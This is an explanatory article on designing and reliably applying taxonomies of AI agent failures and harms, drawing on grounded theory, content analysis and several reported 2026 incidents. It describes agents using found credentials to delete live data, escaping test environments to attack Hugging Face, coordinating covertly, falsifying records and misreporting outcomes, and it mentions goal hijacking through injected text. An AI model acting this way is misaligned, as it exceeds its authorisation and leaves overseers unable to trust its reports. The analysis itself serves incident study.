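# Keeping categories of AI agent harm stable and reliable while findings are still emerging

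## What an agent harm taxonomy is for, and why its categories change

An agent harm taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting what goes wrong when AI agents act on someone's behalf. Agents are AI systems that pursue a task over several steps by calling tools or acting on other systems, for example by searching files, running code or filling in web forms. Companies that build agents, laboratories that test them and public bodies that oversee them want to know which kinds of harm occur, how often, and whether the numbers are rising. Someone has to define the categories before anyone can count the harms in each.

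Some of the material comes from agents in ordinary use. Much of the rest comes from red-team campaigns, which are organised efforts to provoke failures in a system before or after its release. Both are usually recorded as traces. A trace is the sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and results in one run. A coder, who may be a person or a model, reads the trace and assigns a category using a codebook, which contains a definition of each category, some examples, and rules for borderline cases.

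A failure is a point where an agent departs from what it was supposed to do, whether or not anyone is hurt. Harm is the actual or potential damage that a failure does to people, property or institutions. Public taxonomies differ in whether they classify failures or harms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) divides them into those that classify why an incident occurred and those that classify what harm it caused.

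### One trace, two labels

In this invented trace, a shop asks an agent to delete duplicate customer records from a test copy of its database. The instructions allow the agent to work only in the test copy.

1. The agent runs a deletion script on the test copy and gets an error: its account can read records but cannot delete them.
2. The agent searches the project's folders and finds a file containing an administrator's password.
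3. The agent logs in with that password and runs the script again. The password belongs to the live database, and the script deletes 212 customer records there.
4. The agent counts the duplicates in the test copy. All of them are still present.
5. The agent tells the shop that it has removed the duplicates from the test copy and met no problems.

Suppose the codebook allows one label per trace, and the options include "unauthorised access" and "false report". One careful reader chooses "unauthorised access" because the agent used a password that nobody had given it, and the rest of the damage followed from that. Another chooses "false report" because the shop could have restored the records from a backup the same afternoon if the agent had told the truth, so the false report did the most to make the loss permanent. Both have read the trace correctly, but they disagree about whether to label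 the failure that started the damage or the one that made it worse, and the codebook has no rule for this. *AgentRx* (2026), a study of failed agent runs, did have one. Its annotators looked for the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent did not recover, which would favour the first reader's label.

A third reader might choose "deception", since the agent had access to the true count at step 4. But the trace contains no evidence of what the agent was trying to do, and a muddled summary would look the same as a dishonest one. The codebook in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) avoids this kind of dispute by basing each of its 12 failure modes on observable evidence rather than inferred intentions.

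*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a similar real case. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. In May and August 2026, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. A coder could reasonably classify this as unauthorised action, poor containment of a test, or a misunderstanding about which form was meant.

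This much disagreement is ordinary. Researchers often measure agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), initial agreement was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of ambiguous boundary cases and inconsistent readings of the finer failure types. The two coders of *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* separately labelled 139 incidents and reached 0.74 to 0.93 on failure modes. But they labelled them after the codebook had settled, and the material was different, so we can't attribute the gap between the two studies to the rule about intentions.

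### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which different coders, or one coder at different times, give the same units the same labels. A unit is whatever receives the label, such as a step, a trace or an incident. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, single out reproducibility, which means that people who work separately but follow the same instructions produce the same data, within a tolerable margin of error. The more these coders agree, and the more units they have labelled, the safer it is to assume that other coders would produce much the same data.

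Validity is the degree to which a label or number captures what it is meant to capture, and high reliability does not guarantee it. Suppose the shop's codebook defines "task completed" as any trace whose final message reports completion and mentions no error. The rule is easy to apply, and two coders who use it on 100 traces agree on every one. But in 15 of those traces, including the one above, the agent's report was false, and both coders labeled all 15 "completed", so their count of completed tasks is wrong. A third coder would repeat the mistake because it comes from the rule. Finding it requires checking the labels against evidence the rule ignores, in this case the contents of the test database after the run.

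Low reliability limits validity, because if two coders give one trace mutually exclusive labels, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is therefore worth measuring early, but it should not be a goal in itself, because the quickest way to raise it is to drop the categories that are hard to see. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which examines agents doing research tasks, reports that failures are easier to settle when they leave a concrete artifact, such as a code file that contradicts the written report, than when recognizing them takes a judgment about the agent's thinking. The researchers kept the harder categories and marked their findings on them as lower-confidence. Dropping those categories would probably have raised agreement, but it would have made the account of the agents' failures less complete.

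### Two research traditions

People who build agent taxonomies borrow from two bodies of method in the social sciences, which have different aims. In the first, grounded theory, the researcher starts without a fixed list of categories and lets them form and change as data arrive. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set it out in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967). *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis* (Glaser, 1965), an article that became a chapter of the book, takes its examples from a study of nurses and dying patients. The nurses responded to each patient according to how great a loss the death would be to family, work or society, and age seemed to be the starting point for that judgment. But they regarded the death of an 85-year-old woman as a great loss because of her "wonderful personality", and the analysts learned that another attribute could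 outweigh age. Glaser did not design the method to guarantee that two analysts with the same data would reach the same results. He wanted some vagueness in it because vagueness helps people form new ideas, and he left the testing of those ideas to other methods, later.

Content analysis developed around the study of newspapers and other mass media, and it prioritizes reproducible results. Klaus Krippendorff, one of its leading methodologists, defines it in a 2004 textbook passage, reproduced in AcaWiki's *Content analysis*, as a technique for "making replicable and valid inferences from texts". In quantitative content analysis, researchers write and pretest the codebook before the main coding begins, then keep the categories fixed. Hayes and Krippendorff describe five trained observers who separately rated newspaper articles about a political challenger on a four-step scale from sure loser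 to likely winner. If such observers cannot agree, the ratings may reflect the observers more than the articles. Hayes and Krippendorff also ask that coders be common enough for another team to find similar people elsewhere, which rules out a codebook that only the people who wrote it can apply.

Many studies of agents use both traditions, one after the other. For *AgentRx*, three annotators wrote short free-form descriptions of each failure and developed categories from them. The team then froze the definitions, allowing no further changes, and used them to code the remaining traces and re-code the earlier ones. This order is sensible for a study with a fixed set of traces, but a team that monitors agents month after month will keep finding new failures after the freeze.

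### Discovery against comparability

A team that holds its categories fixed will miss new kinds of failure, or will only see them accumulate under "other". Microsoft's red team published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025, based on interviews, threat modelling and early operational experience. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories after a year of attacks on deployed systems. One covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, which had no dedicated category in the first version. An attacker can mislead these agents with text too small for a human to read. Microsoft reports that the year of testing confirmed some of its predictions, disproved others, and revealed failures that nobody had anticipated.

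The same thing happens on a smaller scale. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes its author's annotation project, where an early taxonomy left out the failure modes that dominated the project's traces, even though public taxonomies already covered related categories. Only the third revision, built from those traces, separated them properly. Sidhu and colleagues argue that a taxonomy organised around AI techniques and designed before the transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) would now sort most incidents into "other".

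So the categories have to change, but each change alters what the counts mean. One of Microsoft's seven additions is goal hijacking, in which an attacker's instructions look like part of the legitimate task and redirect the agent's final goal without fully taking the agent over. The 2025 version had a category for agent compromise but did not distinguish the two well enough. A hypothetical team logs 40 cases of agent compromise in spring under the old list. In autumn it logs 40 cases with the same mix under the new list, and its coders file 28 as agent compromise and 12 as goal hijacking. A chart would show compromise down by 30 per cent and a new threat appearing, although the agents fail just as they did before.

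Adding categories can also inflate the total number of harms counted. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* takes ten harm categories from an earlier framework and adds three, including psychological harm. One incident can cause several types of harm, so it can be counted in several categories. The sum of harm labels for the same incidents will therefore tend to be larger with thirteen categories than with ten.

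Grounded theory is little help here because it was not designed to produce counts. When a new category emerges after hundreds of pages of coding, Glaser advises analysts on large studies not to re-code the earlier pages straight away. They should look for the category from then on, and go back only if it remains unsettled and matters to the theory. This saves a great deal of work for someone developing a theory, but in a trend line the category will have a count of zero for all the earlier material merely because nobody was looking for it.

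Categories can differ between teams as well as over time. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) compares a codebook that software derived from agent traces with one that human experts built from the same traces. Both describe agents that stop adapting to feedback, but the human codebook attributes the problem to particular parts of the agent's reasoning, while the automated one describes only observable behaviour. The study treats the match as mutual confirmation, which is fair for discovery, but the categories don't correspond closely enough to compare their frequencies. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues note that none of these taxonomies has been applied across the full database. They list as an open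 problem how to keep categories meaningful as technology changes without "continual revision that breaks comparability over time".

### Decisions that rest on the counts

First, counting the failures in each category helps engineers decide what to fix. If the shop's traces are mostly labelled "unauthorised access", its engineers will remove stray passwords and limit what the agent's accounts can access. If they are mostly labelled "false report", the engineers will build a check that compares each report with the database. Microsoft's team found that bypassing human approval was the failure it exploited most consistently, and now tells operators to audit their approval screens as a security control.

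Two Anthropic reports show how reclassifying an incident can change the obvious remedy. In July 2026 the company described three incidents in which its models broke into the real systems of outside organisations during security exercises. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic judged the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software and settings around the model. In September it reported two recurring alignment issues across the incidents: biased reasoning, in which the model disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and recklessness. Both readings can be true, and Anthropic had already acknowledged in July that the line between them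 is not sharp. But in a table with one cause per incident, the cases would move from operational failure to alignment failure, and the obvious remedy would change from fixing test environments to retraining models.

Counts also help people judge whether a new release is safer than the last one, often through attack success rates, the share of its goals that a red team achieved. In the July cases, the oldest of the three models recognised that its target was real and carried on, while the newest stopped. Anthropic called this consistent with improvement, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. According to SecurityWeek, the first review had missed a batch of transcripts, and scanning them revealed a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Comparing releases therefore requires searching for incidents in the same way, as well as using the same categories.

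Under some regulations, an event's category can determine whether anyone has to report it. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the EU AI Act requires notice of a "serious incident" within 2 days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, within 10 days if someone dies, and within 15 days otherwise. California's SB 53 covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer, even if no one is injured, when this happens outside a test designed to elicit them and materially raises catastrophic risk. Coders who disagree about whether a model's behavior was "deceptive" could therefore disagree about whether the law requires a report.

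These definitions have already led to different results for the same event. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* records that OpenAI notified the EU authorities, while California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported the gap in the state's law that September. According to Hoefer, a White House task force said a month later, after the visa applications came to light, that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Developers that comply must still decide whether to count 20 forms on a government website as one incident or 20.

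## Deciding what counts as one case and what is being classified

A codebook has to define what counts as one case before anyone labels anything, because the same 20 visa applications could be counted as one incident or 20. It also needs a threshold for which events to include and a rule on whether one case can have several labels. These choices can change the count by a large factor even when the agents' behavior stays the same.

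### Steps, traces and incidents

Content analysts use the term "unitising" for dividing material into units. For agents, the unit is usually a step (a message, or a tool call with its result), a trace or an incident. An incident can span many traces, and one long trace can contain two unrelated incidents.

The shop's trace, in which an agent deleted 212 live customer records, counts as one case if the unit is the incident or the failed trace. If the unit is the step, it contains at least two failures: the unauthorised login and the false report. A stricter coder might add a third, because the agent searched the project's folders after the system had blocked the deletion.

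Labeling steps suits engineers who want to know where in a run to put a check. Labeling whole traces suits someone who wants to know how many runs go wrong, although a run with five failures then counts the same as a run with one. Regulators and the public mostly ask about incidents, which are the hardest to delimit. A team with the resources should label steps and record which trace and incident each step belongs to, because step labels can be totaled by trace or incident later, while splitting a trace label into steps means reading the trace again.

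### One break-in, many counts

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents shows how much the counts can differ. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated it with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

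The AI Incident Database files the whole affair as one case, *Incident 1604*, with 12 reports attached. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also describes a single intrusion, but its log of the attacker's actions contains more than 17,000 events. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that detects events as clusters of news articles, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. At least ten of the monitor's records, dated from July 21 to September 6, include the break-in.

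| What someone counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in an edited database | 1 | AI Incident Database |
| Records in a monitor that clusters news articles | at least 10 | OECD |
| Agents that joined the attack | about 700 | METR |
| Agents that used the message board | about 1,200 | METR |
| Events in the log of the intrusion | more than 17,000 | Hugging Face |
| Messages and files on the board | more than 70,000 | METR |
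| Stored entries that made up those messages and files | about 1.2 million | METR |

The last two rows describe the same material. Each file took up hundreds or thousands of entries, so a coder who counted every entry as a message would overstate the traffic by a factor of about 17.

The figure of 700 depends on a definition too. METR had a language model read the transcripts and flag agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something that clearly served the attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) says that 700 agents "directly attacked" the company, a narrower definition that could give a lower count. The count also depended on how many transcripts METR had. It began with about 285, too few to identify 700 attackers however good the codebook. OpenAI later estimated that these held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity,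 and the final set had about 1,300.

For deciding what to repair, this is better described as one incident than as hundreds of failures. The agents shared an environment that did not isolate them as intended, and many of those that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that were impossible to solve by the permitted route. Measuring how readily a model joins an attack requires counting agents, but the 700 did not decide independently. They passed work to one another, and when METR sampled 30 agents at random, 9 had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Treating them as 700 separate trials would therefore overstate the evidence. A sensible record would list one incident and give the number of participating agents in a separate field.

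The choice also affects every other category in the table. Suppose a laboratory logs the break-in along with 50 unrelated failures, each in a single trace, and 10 of the 50 are unauthorised access. Unauthorised access makes up 11 of 51 cases (22 per cent) if the laboratory counts incidents, but 710 of 750 (95 per cent) if it counts traces. The combined share of the other categories falls from 78 per cent to 5 per cent.

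Coders also have to decide which events belong to one incident. OpenAI set June 26 to July 13 as the period for METR's investigation, which left out earlier events in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. An OECD record from July 28, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), describes breaches of Hugging Face and four other platforms. Coders would count five incidents in that description if they treated each victim separately, but only one if they grouped events by common cause. The AI Incident Database groups by similarity, recording a later case with the same causes, harms and AI system as a "variant" of the first rather than listing it separately.

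The OECD's monitor sometimes splits one incident into several records and sometimes merges several incidents into one. New stories about the same break-in produced new records, while *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the break-in with the takeover of a programming site. A monthly total of such records therefore reflects press coverage as much as agents' behavior. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to decide when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. Until this is settled, each team has to write its own rule. For example, a team could count failures as one incident if they share a cause and a system and occur no more than seven days apart.

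### Harm, near misses and tests

A threshold determines which events enter the data. Suppose a team has 200 traces of agent failures, 150 from a red-team campaign in a closed test environment and 50 from ordinary use. Of the 50 failures in ordinary use, 12 did damage, 20 would have done damage if a person or a safeguard had not stopped the agent, and 18 could not have hurt anyone. If the team counts only realised harm, it reports 12 cases. Adding near misses brings the total to 32, and adding test behaviour brings it to 182. The 18 harmless failures enter only if the taxonomy classifies failures as well as harms.

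A rule that counts only realised harm excludes nearly everything a well-contained red-team campaign finds. Each case should carry a status, such as "harm", "near miss", "test" or "no plausible harm", so that readers can apply their own threshold.

Attempts raise a similar problem. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents took 17,600 actions during the attack on Hugging Face and that most failed. An employee who worked on the company's technical review said that every destructive command to its cloud services ran in a mode that only simulates the result. The codebook has to specify whether a simulated deletion counts as a near miss, a harmless probe or a step in a successful attack, because coders can't determine this from the log.

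Even "realised harm" needs defining. The OECD uses "AI incident" for actual harm and "AI hazard" for potential harm, and a model assigns these labels in its monitor. The first record of the break-in, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), labels it an incident, saying it disrupted critical infrastructure. Ten days later, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) labels the events a hazard because "no direct harm has occurred yet", although its own summary mentions breaches at two technology companies, Hugging Face and Modal. Both labels can be right only if unauthorised access counts as harm in one record but not in the other.

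Laws and public databases differ on what counts as a case. The table below follows the wording that Sidhu and colleagues quoted in July 2026. Its last two columns apply each rule to the shop's trace, first as it happened and then as if the live database had rejected the deletion.

| Definition | What it covers | 212 records deleted | Deletion refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI incident" | Injury or harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; harm to property, communities or the environment | Probably, as harm to property | No, but possibly a hazard |
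| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Only if the harm is "serious" or breaches such a law | No, unless the attempt breaches such a law |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Death or bodily injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer that raises catastrophic risk | No | No |
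| AI Incident Database, "AI incident" | An "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" involving an AI system | Yes, once someone alleges it | Yes, as near harm |

The word "alleged" in the last row sets a lower standard of proof than the other three rows do, so the database can include a case before anyone has confirmed it. SB 53's deception clause is the only part of the two laws written to cover events that have not yet hurt anyone. New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition. An earlier version of the act would have required death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage.

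These legal definitions exist to trigger duties, and they make poor thresholds for a team's own data. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists seven separate design choices for a reporting system, including how far a risk has materialised, who reports, and whether the law compels them. A team can also keep these choices separate by collecting broadly and adding a yes-or-no field for each legal test. Its data will then include near misses, which Sidhu and colleagues say mature high-risk industries track systematically and the AI field mostly does not.

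The threshold should also state what role the AI system must have played. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) criticises a public repository for listing smog from an xAI data centre's gas turbines as an AI incident. The smog is a harm connected to AI, but no AI system's behaviour produced it. For an agent taxonomy, a useful test is whether a coder can point to something the agent did or failed to do.

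### One label or several

Suppose a team has 100 failed traces. Unauthorised access occurs in 60, a false report in 55, and both in 15. In those 15, the access came first and the false report did more damage.

| Labelling rule | Unauthorised access | False report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure that occurs | 60 | 55 | 115 |
| Earliest failure only | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Most damaging failure only | 45 | 55 | 100 |

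The "earliest" rule cuts the count of false reports by more than a quarter, even though everyone's reading of each trace stays the same. Giving each trace a single label makes the counts add up to the number of traces, but it undercounts failures that usually occur alongside others. In the Hugging Face case, METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified part of their own record. If a codebook allowed one label per transcript and gave priority to joining the attack, the count of falsified records would omit any of these transcripts in which the agent had also joined the attack.

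Allowing several labels per trace avoids this loss, but readers can no longer treat the category counts as shares of a whole, and coders have to decide whether each category applies to each trace. A workable compromise is to record every label that applies and use a written rule to choose one as primary. The team can then publish counts of all labels and of primary labels alone.

### Cause, behaviour, harm and severity

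Sometimes a case seems to need several labels only because the list mixes different kinds of category. Suppose the options are "exposed password", "unauthorised access", "data loss" and "critical failure". The shop's trace could fit all four, because the first is a cause, the second a behaviour, the third a harm and the fourth a level of severity. Coders who must pick one will choose differently even when they agree on what happened.

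The remedy is to record cause, behaviour, harm and severity in separate fields. In the shop's case, the cause is a live password left in a project folder, the behaviours are unauthorised access and a false report, and the harm is the loss of customer records. Severity depends on facts outside the trace, such as whether a backup exists, so it can change after the other labels are settled. Agarwal and Nene propose a similar database design, with fields for cause, severity and eight types of harm. The two public databases they compared had no field for cause or severity.

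Two separate fields can still record the same idea. In Agarwal and Nene's taxonomy for telecoms and power networks, "predictive maintenance failure" is a type of incident and "predictive maintenance error" is a cause. A coder who picks one will nearly always pick the other, so the second field adds little information.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) tests whether people can apply such a separation. It contains 1,000 synthetic agent traces, 497 of them unsafe. Each unsafe trace gets one label for risk source (8 options), one for failure mode (14) and one for harm (10). The risk source is the earliest factor that made the situation unsafe, and the failure mode is the dominant unsafe behaviour. The harm is the main consequence, whether it happened or was clearly intended. When several labels are plausible, coders choose the one most central to the chain of causes.

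Three graduate students with a background in agent safety independently labelled 50 of the unsafe traces. On average, they matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7 per cent of the time for both risk source and harm, and 67.3 per cent of the time for failure mode. All three did worst on failure mode, with scores between 60 and 72 per cent.

Part of the gap may come from the number of options, since failure mode has the longest list and these percentages are not corrected for chance. The definitions also overlap. Trusting a tool's output without checking it counts as "improper tool use", and passing on unverified information is a separate category, but an agent that repeats a false search result does both. Li and colleagues attribute the lower figure to categories that are closer in meaning. The fields overlap too, since the failure mode "unauthorized information disclosure" will usually lead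 to the harm "privacy and confidentiality harm". The benchmark has no field for severity, so a leaked email address and a leaked medical archive would get the same harm label.

These percentages measure agreement with a reference label, not agreement between coders. Two people who each match the reference on 70 per cent of traces could agree with each other on 40 to 100 per cent. To produce the reference labels, software chose a combination of categories and generated a trace to fit it, and five reviewers then checked all 1,000 traces. They changed the verdict of safe or unsafe on only 5 traces, but made 165 corrections to the finer labels, across 129 traces. People settle whether something went wrong far more easily than what to call it, so a team short of time could publish its verdicts well before its finer labels.

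### Finding a failure and naming it

When the unit is smaller than a trace, coders have to locate the failure before they can label it, and they can disagree about the location or the label. Two coders may both choose "unauthorised access" for the shop's trace, while one attaches it to the step where the agent found the password and the other to the step where it logged in. Or both may pick the final message, but one labels it "false report" and the other "deception".

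Measuring agreement only on the names of failures can hide serious disagreement about where they occur. Suppose two coders each mark 60 failing steps in the same set of traces, and 40 of the steps coincide. They choose the same name for 36 of those 40, which is 90 per cent agreement. But that figure leaves out the 40 steps that only one coder marked. Of the 80 different steps marked in total, the coders agreed on both place and name for only 36, or 45 per cent.

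Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, studied location directly. They collected 220 failed traces from three agent systems and asked three experienced annotators to identify the decisive step and the component responsible, such as a planner, a searcher or a verifier. The decisive step is the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable:

*t\** = the smallest *t* such that every feasible continuation after step *t* ends in failure.

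Under this rule, the decisive mistake can come after the first visible one. If a searcher invents a fact and a verifier meant to catch such errors lets it through, the verifier's step is decisive, because the system could still have recovered until then.

In the first round of labelling, Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the decisive step. The gap is partly due to the task, because only one component acts at each step. Annotators who choose the same step therefore always choose the same component, but they can agree on the component and still choose different steps. It is unclear how much evidence supports either figure, because the team divided the traces evenly among the annotators in that round and we don't know how many traces more than one person labelled. The annotators later reached unanimous labels through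 discussion, which produced a usable reference set but no further evidence that new annotators would choose the same steps.

The rule is hard to apply to the shop's trace because the decisive step depends on which outcome counts as the failure. If the failure is that live records disappeared, the decisive step is the one where the agent ran the script on the live database. If the failure is that the records were permanently lost, the decisive step is the later false report, which kept the shop from restoring them. Even after the report, someone at the shop might have checked the database, so whether the loss was "inevitable" depends on what the coder thinks could feasibly have happened next. A location rule therefore has to specify the outcome whose origin coders are looking for and which later checks they may assume would have worked.

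Coders also need traces with enough information to locate each failure. Chen and colleagues examined 184 failures in an earlier benchmark that recorded each agent's output but not the instructions and context it received. They judged that developers could not reliably locate at least 21 per cent of the failures from those logs. Before rewriting the codebook to settle disagreements about where a failure lies, a team should check whether coders can see the agent's inputs.

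## Deriving categories from early findings and writing the codebook

Once a team knows what counts as a case, it needs categories for the cases. It can build them from its own traces or borrow them from a published list, and most teams do both. Grounded theory provides a procedure for building categories, and five short traces are enough to illustrate most of that procedure.

### Coding the first traces

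The procedure starts with open coding, in which a coder reads the material closely and attaches a short descriptive label, called a code, to everything that might matter. These codes should describe what happened, because an early guess about causes is hard to remove later. The table shows five invented traces, beginning with the shop's.

| Agent | What happens in the trace | Open codes |
|---|---|---|
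| Shop agent | After an error, it deletes live records using a password it found. It counts the test duplicates, finds them all in place, and reports that it removed them. | "uses a password it found"; "reports removal after counting duplicates" |
| Coding agent | Its task is to fix a bug and run the tests. The test run times out. It reports that all tests pass. | "test run never finishes"; "reports tests as passed" |
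| Travel agent | Its task is to book a hotel room. The hotel's site returns "payment pending". It tells the traveller that the room is booked. | "treats pending as confirmed" |
| Research agent | Its task is to summarise 12 contracts. It opens seven, and the eighth fails to load. Its summary begins "Across all 12 contracts". | "stops reading early"; "reports full coverage" |
| Clean-up agent | Its task is to clear cached images. It deletes them, and a folder of invoices as well. It reports that the cache is clear. | "deletes outside the request"; "leaves a deletion out of the report" |

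The coder now has nine codes but no categories. They form categories by constant comparison, which means comparing each passage with the passages already in a category before adding it.

The shop agent and the coding agent look alike, so the coder creates a category called "false success" for their reports. The shop's duplicates are still there, but nobody knows whether the coding agent's tests would have passed, so "false" is too strong for its report. Both agents claim more than the trace supports. The coder therefore renames the category "misreports the outcome", which also fits the travel agent.

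The coder had opened a separate category, "overstates coverage", for the research agent because reading documents seemed different from testing code. But both the research agent and the coding agent report work as finished when the trace shows it stopped partway, so the coder merges the two categories. Only the kind of task differs, which the coder can record in a separate field.

At first the coder also files the clean-up agent under "misreports the outcome". But its report is true, since the cache is clear, and only fails to mention the invoices. An engineer could catch the other four agents by checking each claim in their reports against the trace, but the clean-up agent would pass that check. To catch it, the engineer would have to search the trace for actions the report leaves out. So the coder splits off a second category, "omits a side effect". The shop agent gets both labels, because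 it never mentioned the live database either.

Whenever a comparison raises a question, the coder stops and writes a memo, which is a dated note about the categories. After these five traces it might read:

> We renamed "false success" because we can't tell whether the coding agent's tests would have passed. Does it matter that the shop agent had the true count, while the coding agent had no result? We're giving both cases the same label for now. In four of the five traces, something got in the agent's way before it reported, so we should look for agents that got stuck and admitted it.

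Memos are easy to skip when the team still has traces to review. But when someone proposes a year later to split the category by whether the agent had the true result, only the memo will show that the team already considered this split and why it held off.

### Relating the categories

Open coding tends to produce far too many codes. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) coded 385 faults from the public issue trackers and code fixes of 40 agent projects. They worked in batches of 25 and met after each batch to settle disagreements and revise their guidelines. They then grouped related codes (axial coding), putting faults in configuring a language model and faults in handling its access tokens, for instance, under "LLM integration problems". Finally, they arranged the groups under four parts of an agent's architecture (selective coding) and ended up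 with 34 types of fault.

Selective coding can also end in a single central idea. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of agents that repair code, groups its categories under one theme, "security-compliance decoupling". For the five invented traces, the central idea might be that an agent's account of its work does not match the record. "Misreports the outcome" and "omits a side effect" would both fall under it.

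Glaser and Strauss later disagreed about these stages in two ways that affect what a coder does. Strauss and Juliet Corbin, in *Basics of Qualitative Research* (1990), gave analysts standard questions for axial coding: what conditions lead to the thing in the category, in what context it happens, what people do about it, and what follows. A coder who asks these questions about "misreports the outcome" finds a possible condition (a blocked step) and a consequence (nobody restores the backup). Glaser thought the questions forced data into a ready-made frame. In his version, the coder has to draw the relations between categories from the data itself.

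The other difference is in selective coding. For Glaser, it means that once a core category is clear, the analyst codes only what bears on it. A team that settled on misreporting as its core category would then stop recording "uses a password it found", so this approach doesn't work for a team that has to count every kind of failure. Agent researchers mostly follow Strauss and Corbin, though they sometimes use Glaser's terms.

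### Choosing the next traces and deciding when to stop

Grounded theory alternates between sampling and analysis, whereas most research completes the sample first. Researchers use gaps in their categories to decide what to collect next, which is known as theoretical sampling. *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026), a study based on interviews with practitioners, used theoretical sampling over three rounds. Its researchers looked for gaps in their coding, then recruited people who were likely to fill them because of their role, field or type of organisation. Each analyst spent about 30 hours on coding and theory-building, not counting the interviews.

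For the invented traces, the next sample, according to the memo, should be agents that got stuck and admitted it. If the team finds many of them, a blocked step can't fully explain misreporting, and the coder would want to know what else differs between the agents that admitted it and those that misreported.

Traces chosen this way can't be used to estimate how common a failure is overall. Suppose the team pulls 50 traces that contain a tool error and finds misreports in 20. That 40 per cent rate applies only to traces with tool errors. If tool errors are rare in ordinary use, the overall rate could be far lower. A team that wants to estimate frequency should set aside a random sample.

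The alternation ends at saturation, usually described as the point where new material stops adding anything, though researchers disagree on what counts as an addition. *Saturation in qualitative research* (Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017) identified four approaches to it. *Qualitative data analysis* sets a demanding standard for theoretical saturation, requiring that no new properties appear and that the existing categories be fully developed. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* collects other definitions, including one that requires little or no change to the codebook and another that requires only that every code has appeared once. According to *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, some studies look for the point by which they had found 80 or 90 per cent of their themes, which researchers can calculate only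 after they finish coding.

The choice of stopping rule affects how much a team reads. Suppose new categories appear only in the first three batches, and the coders' only later change is to rewrite a definition in the fifth. A team that stops after two batches in a row without a new category reads five batches, while one that waits for two in a row without any change to the codebook reads seven. Readers therefore learn very little from "We reached saturation" unless the team also states its rule.

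Three agent studies give enough detail for readers to assess their evidence that no more categories were needed. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* stopped coding when two consecutive batches of 50 traces produced no new codes. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO's AI Agent Team, 2025) applied its finished categories to 36 runs by two agents it had not used to develop them, and needed no new ones. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* checked a random sample of 280 database records that its search had not selected. It found 23 incidents that belonged in the study, all of which fitted the existing categories.

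A little probability shows what these checks can rule out. If a share *p* of all further cases needs a new category, the chance of meeting none of them in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The largest *p* that would still produce such a clean run 5 per cent of the time is:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Study | Cases in a row with nothing new | Share of further cases that could still need a new category |
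|---|---|---|
| *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* | 100 | up to 3% |
| OPPO's AI Agent Team | 36 | up to 8% |
| *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* | 23 | up to 12% |

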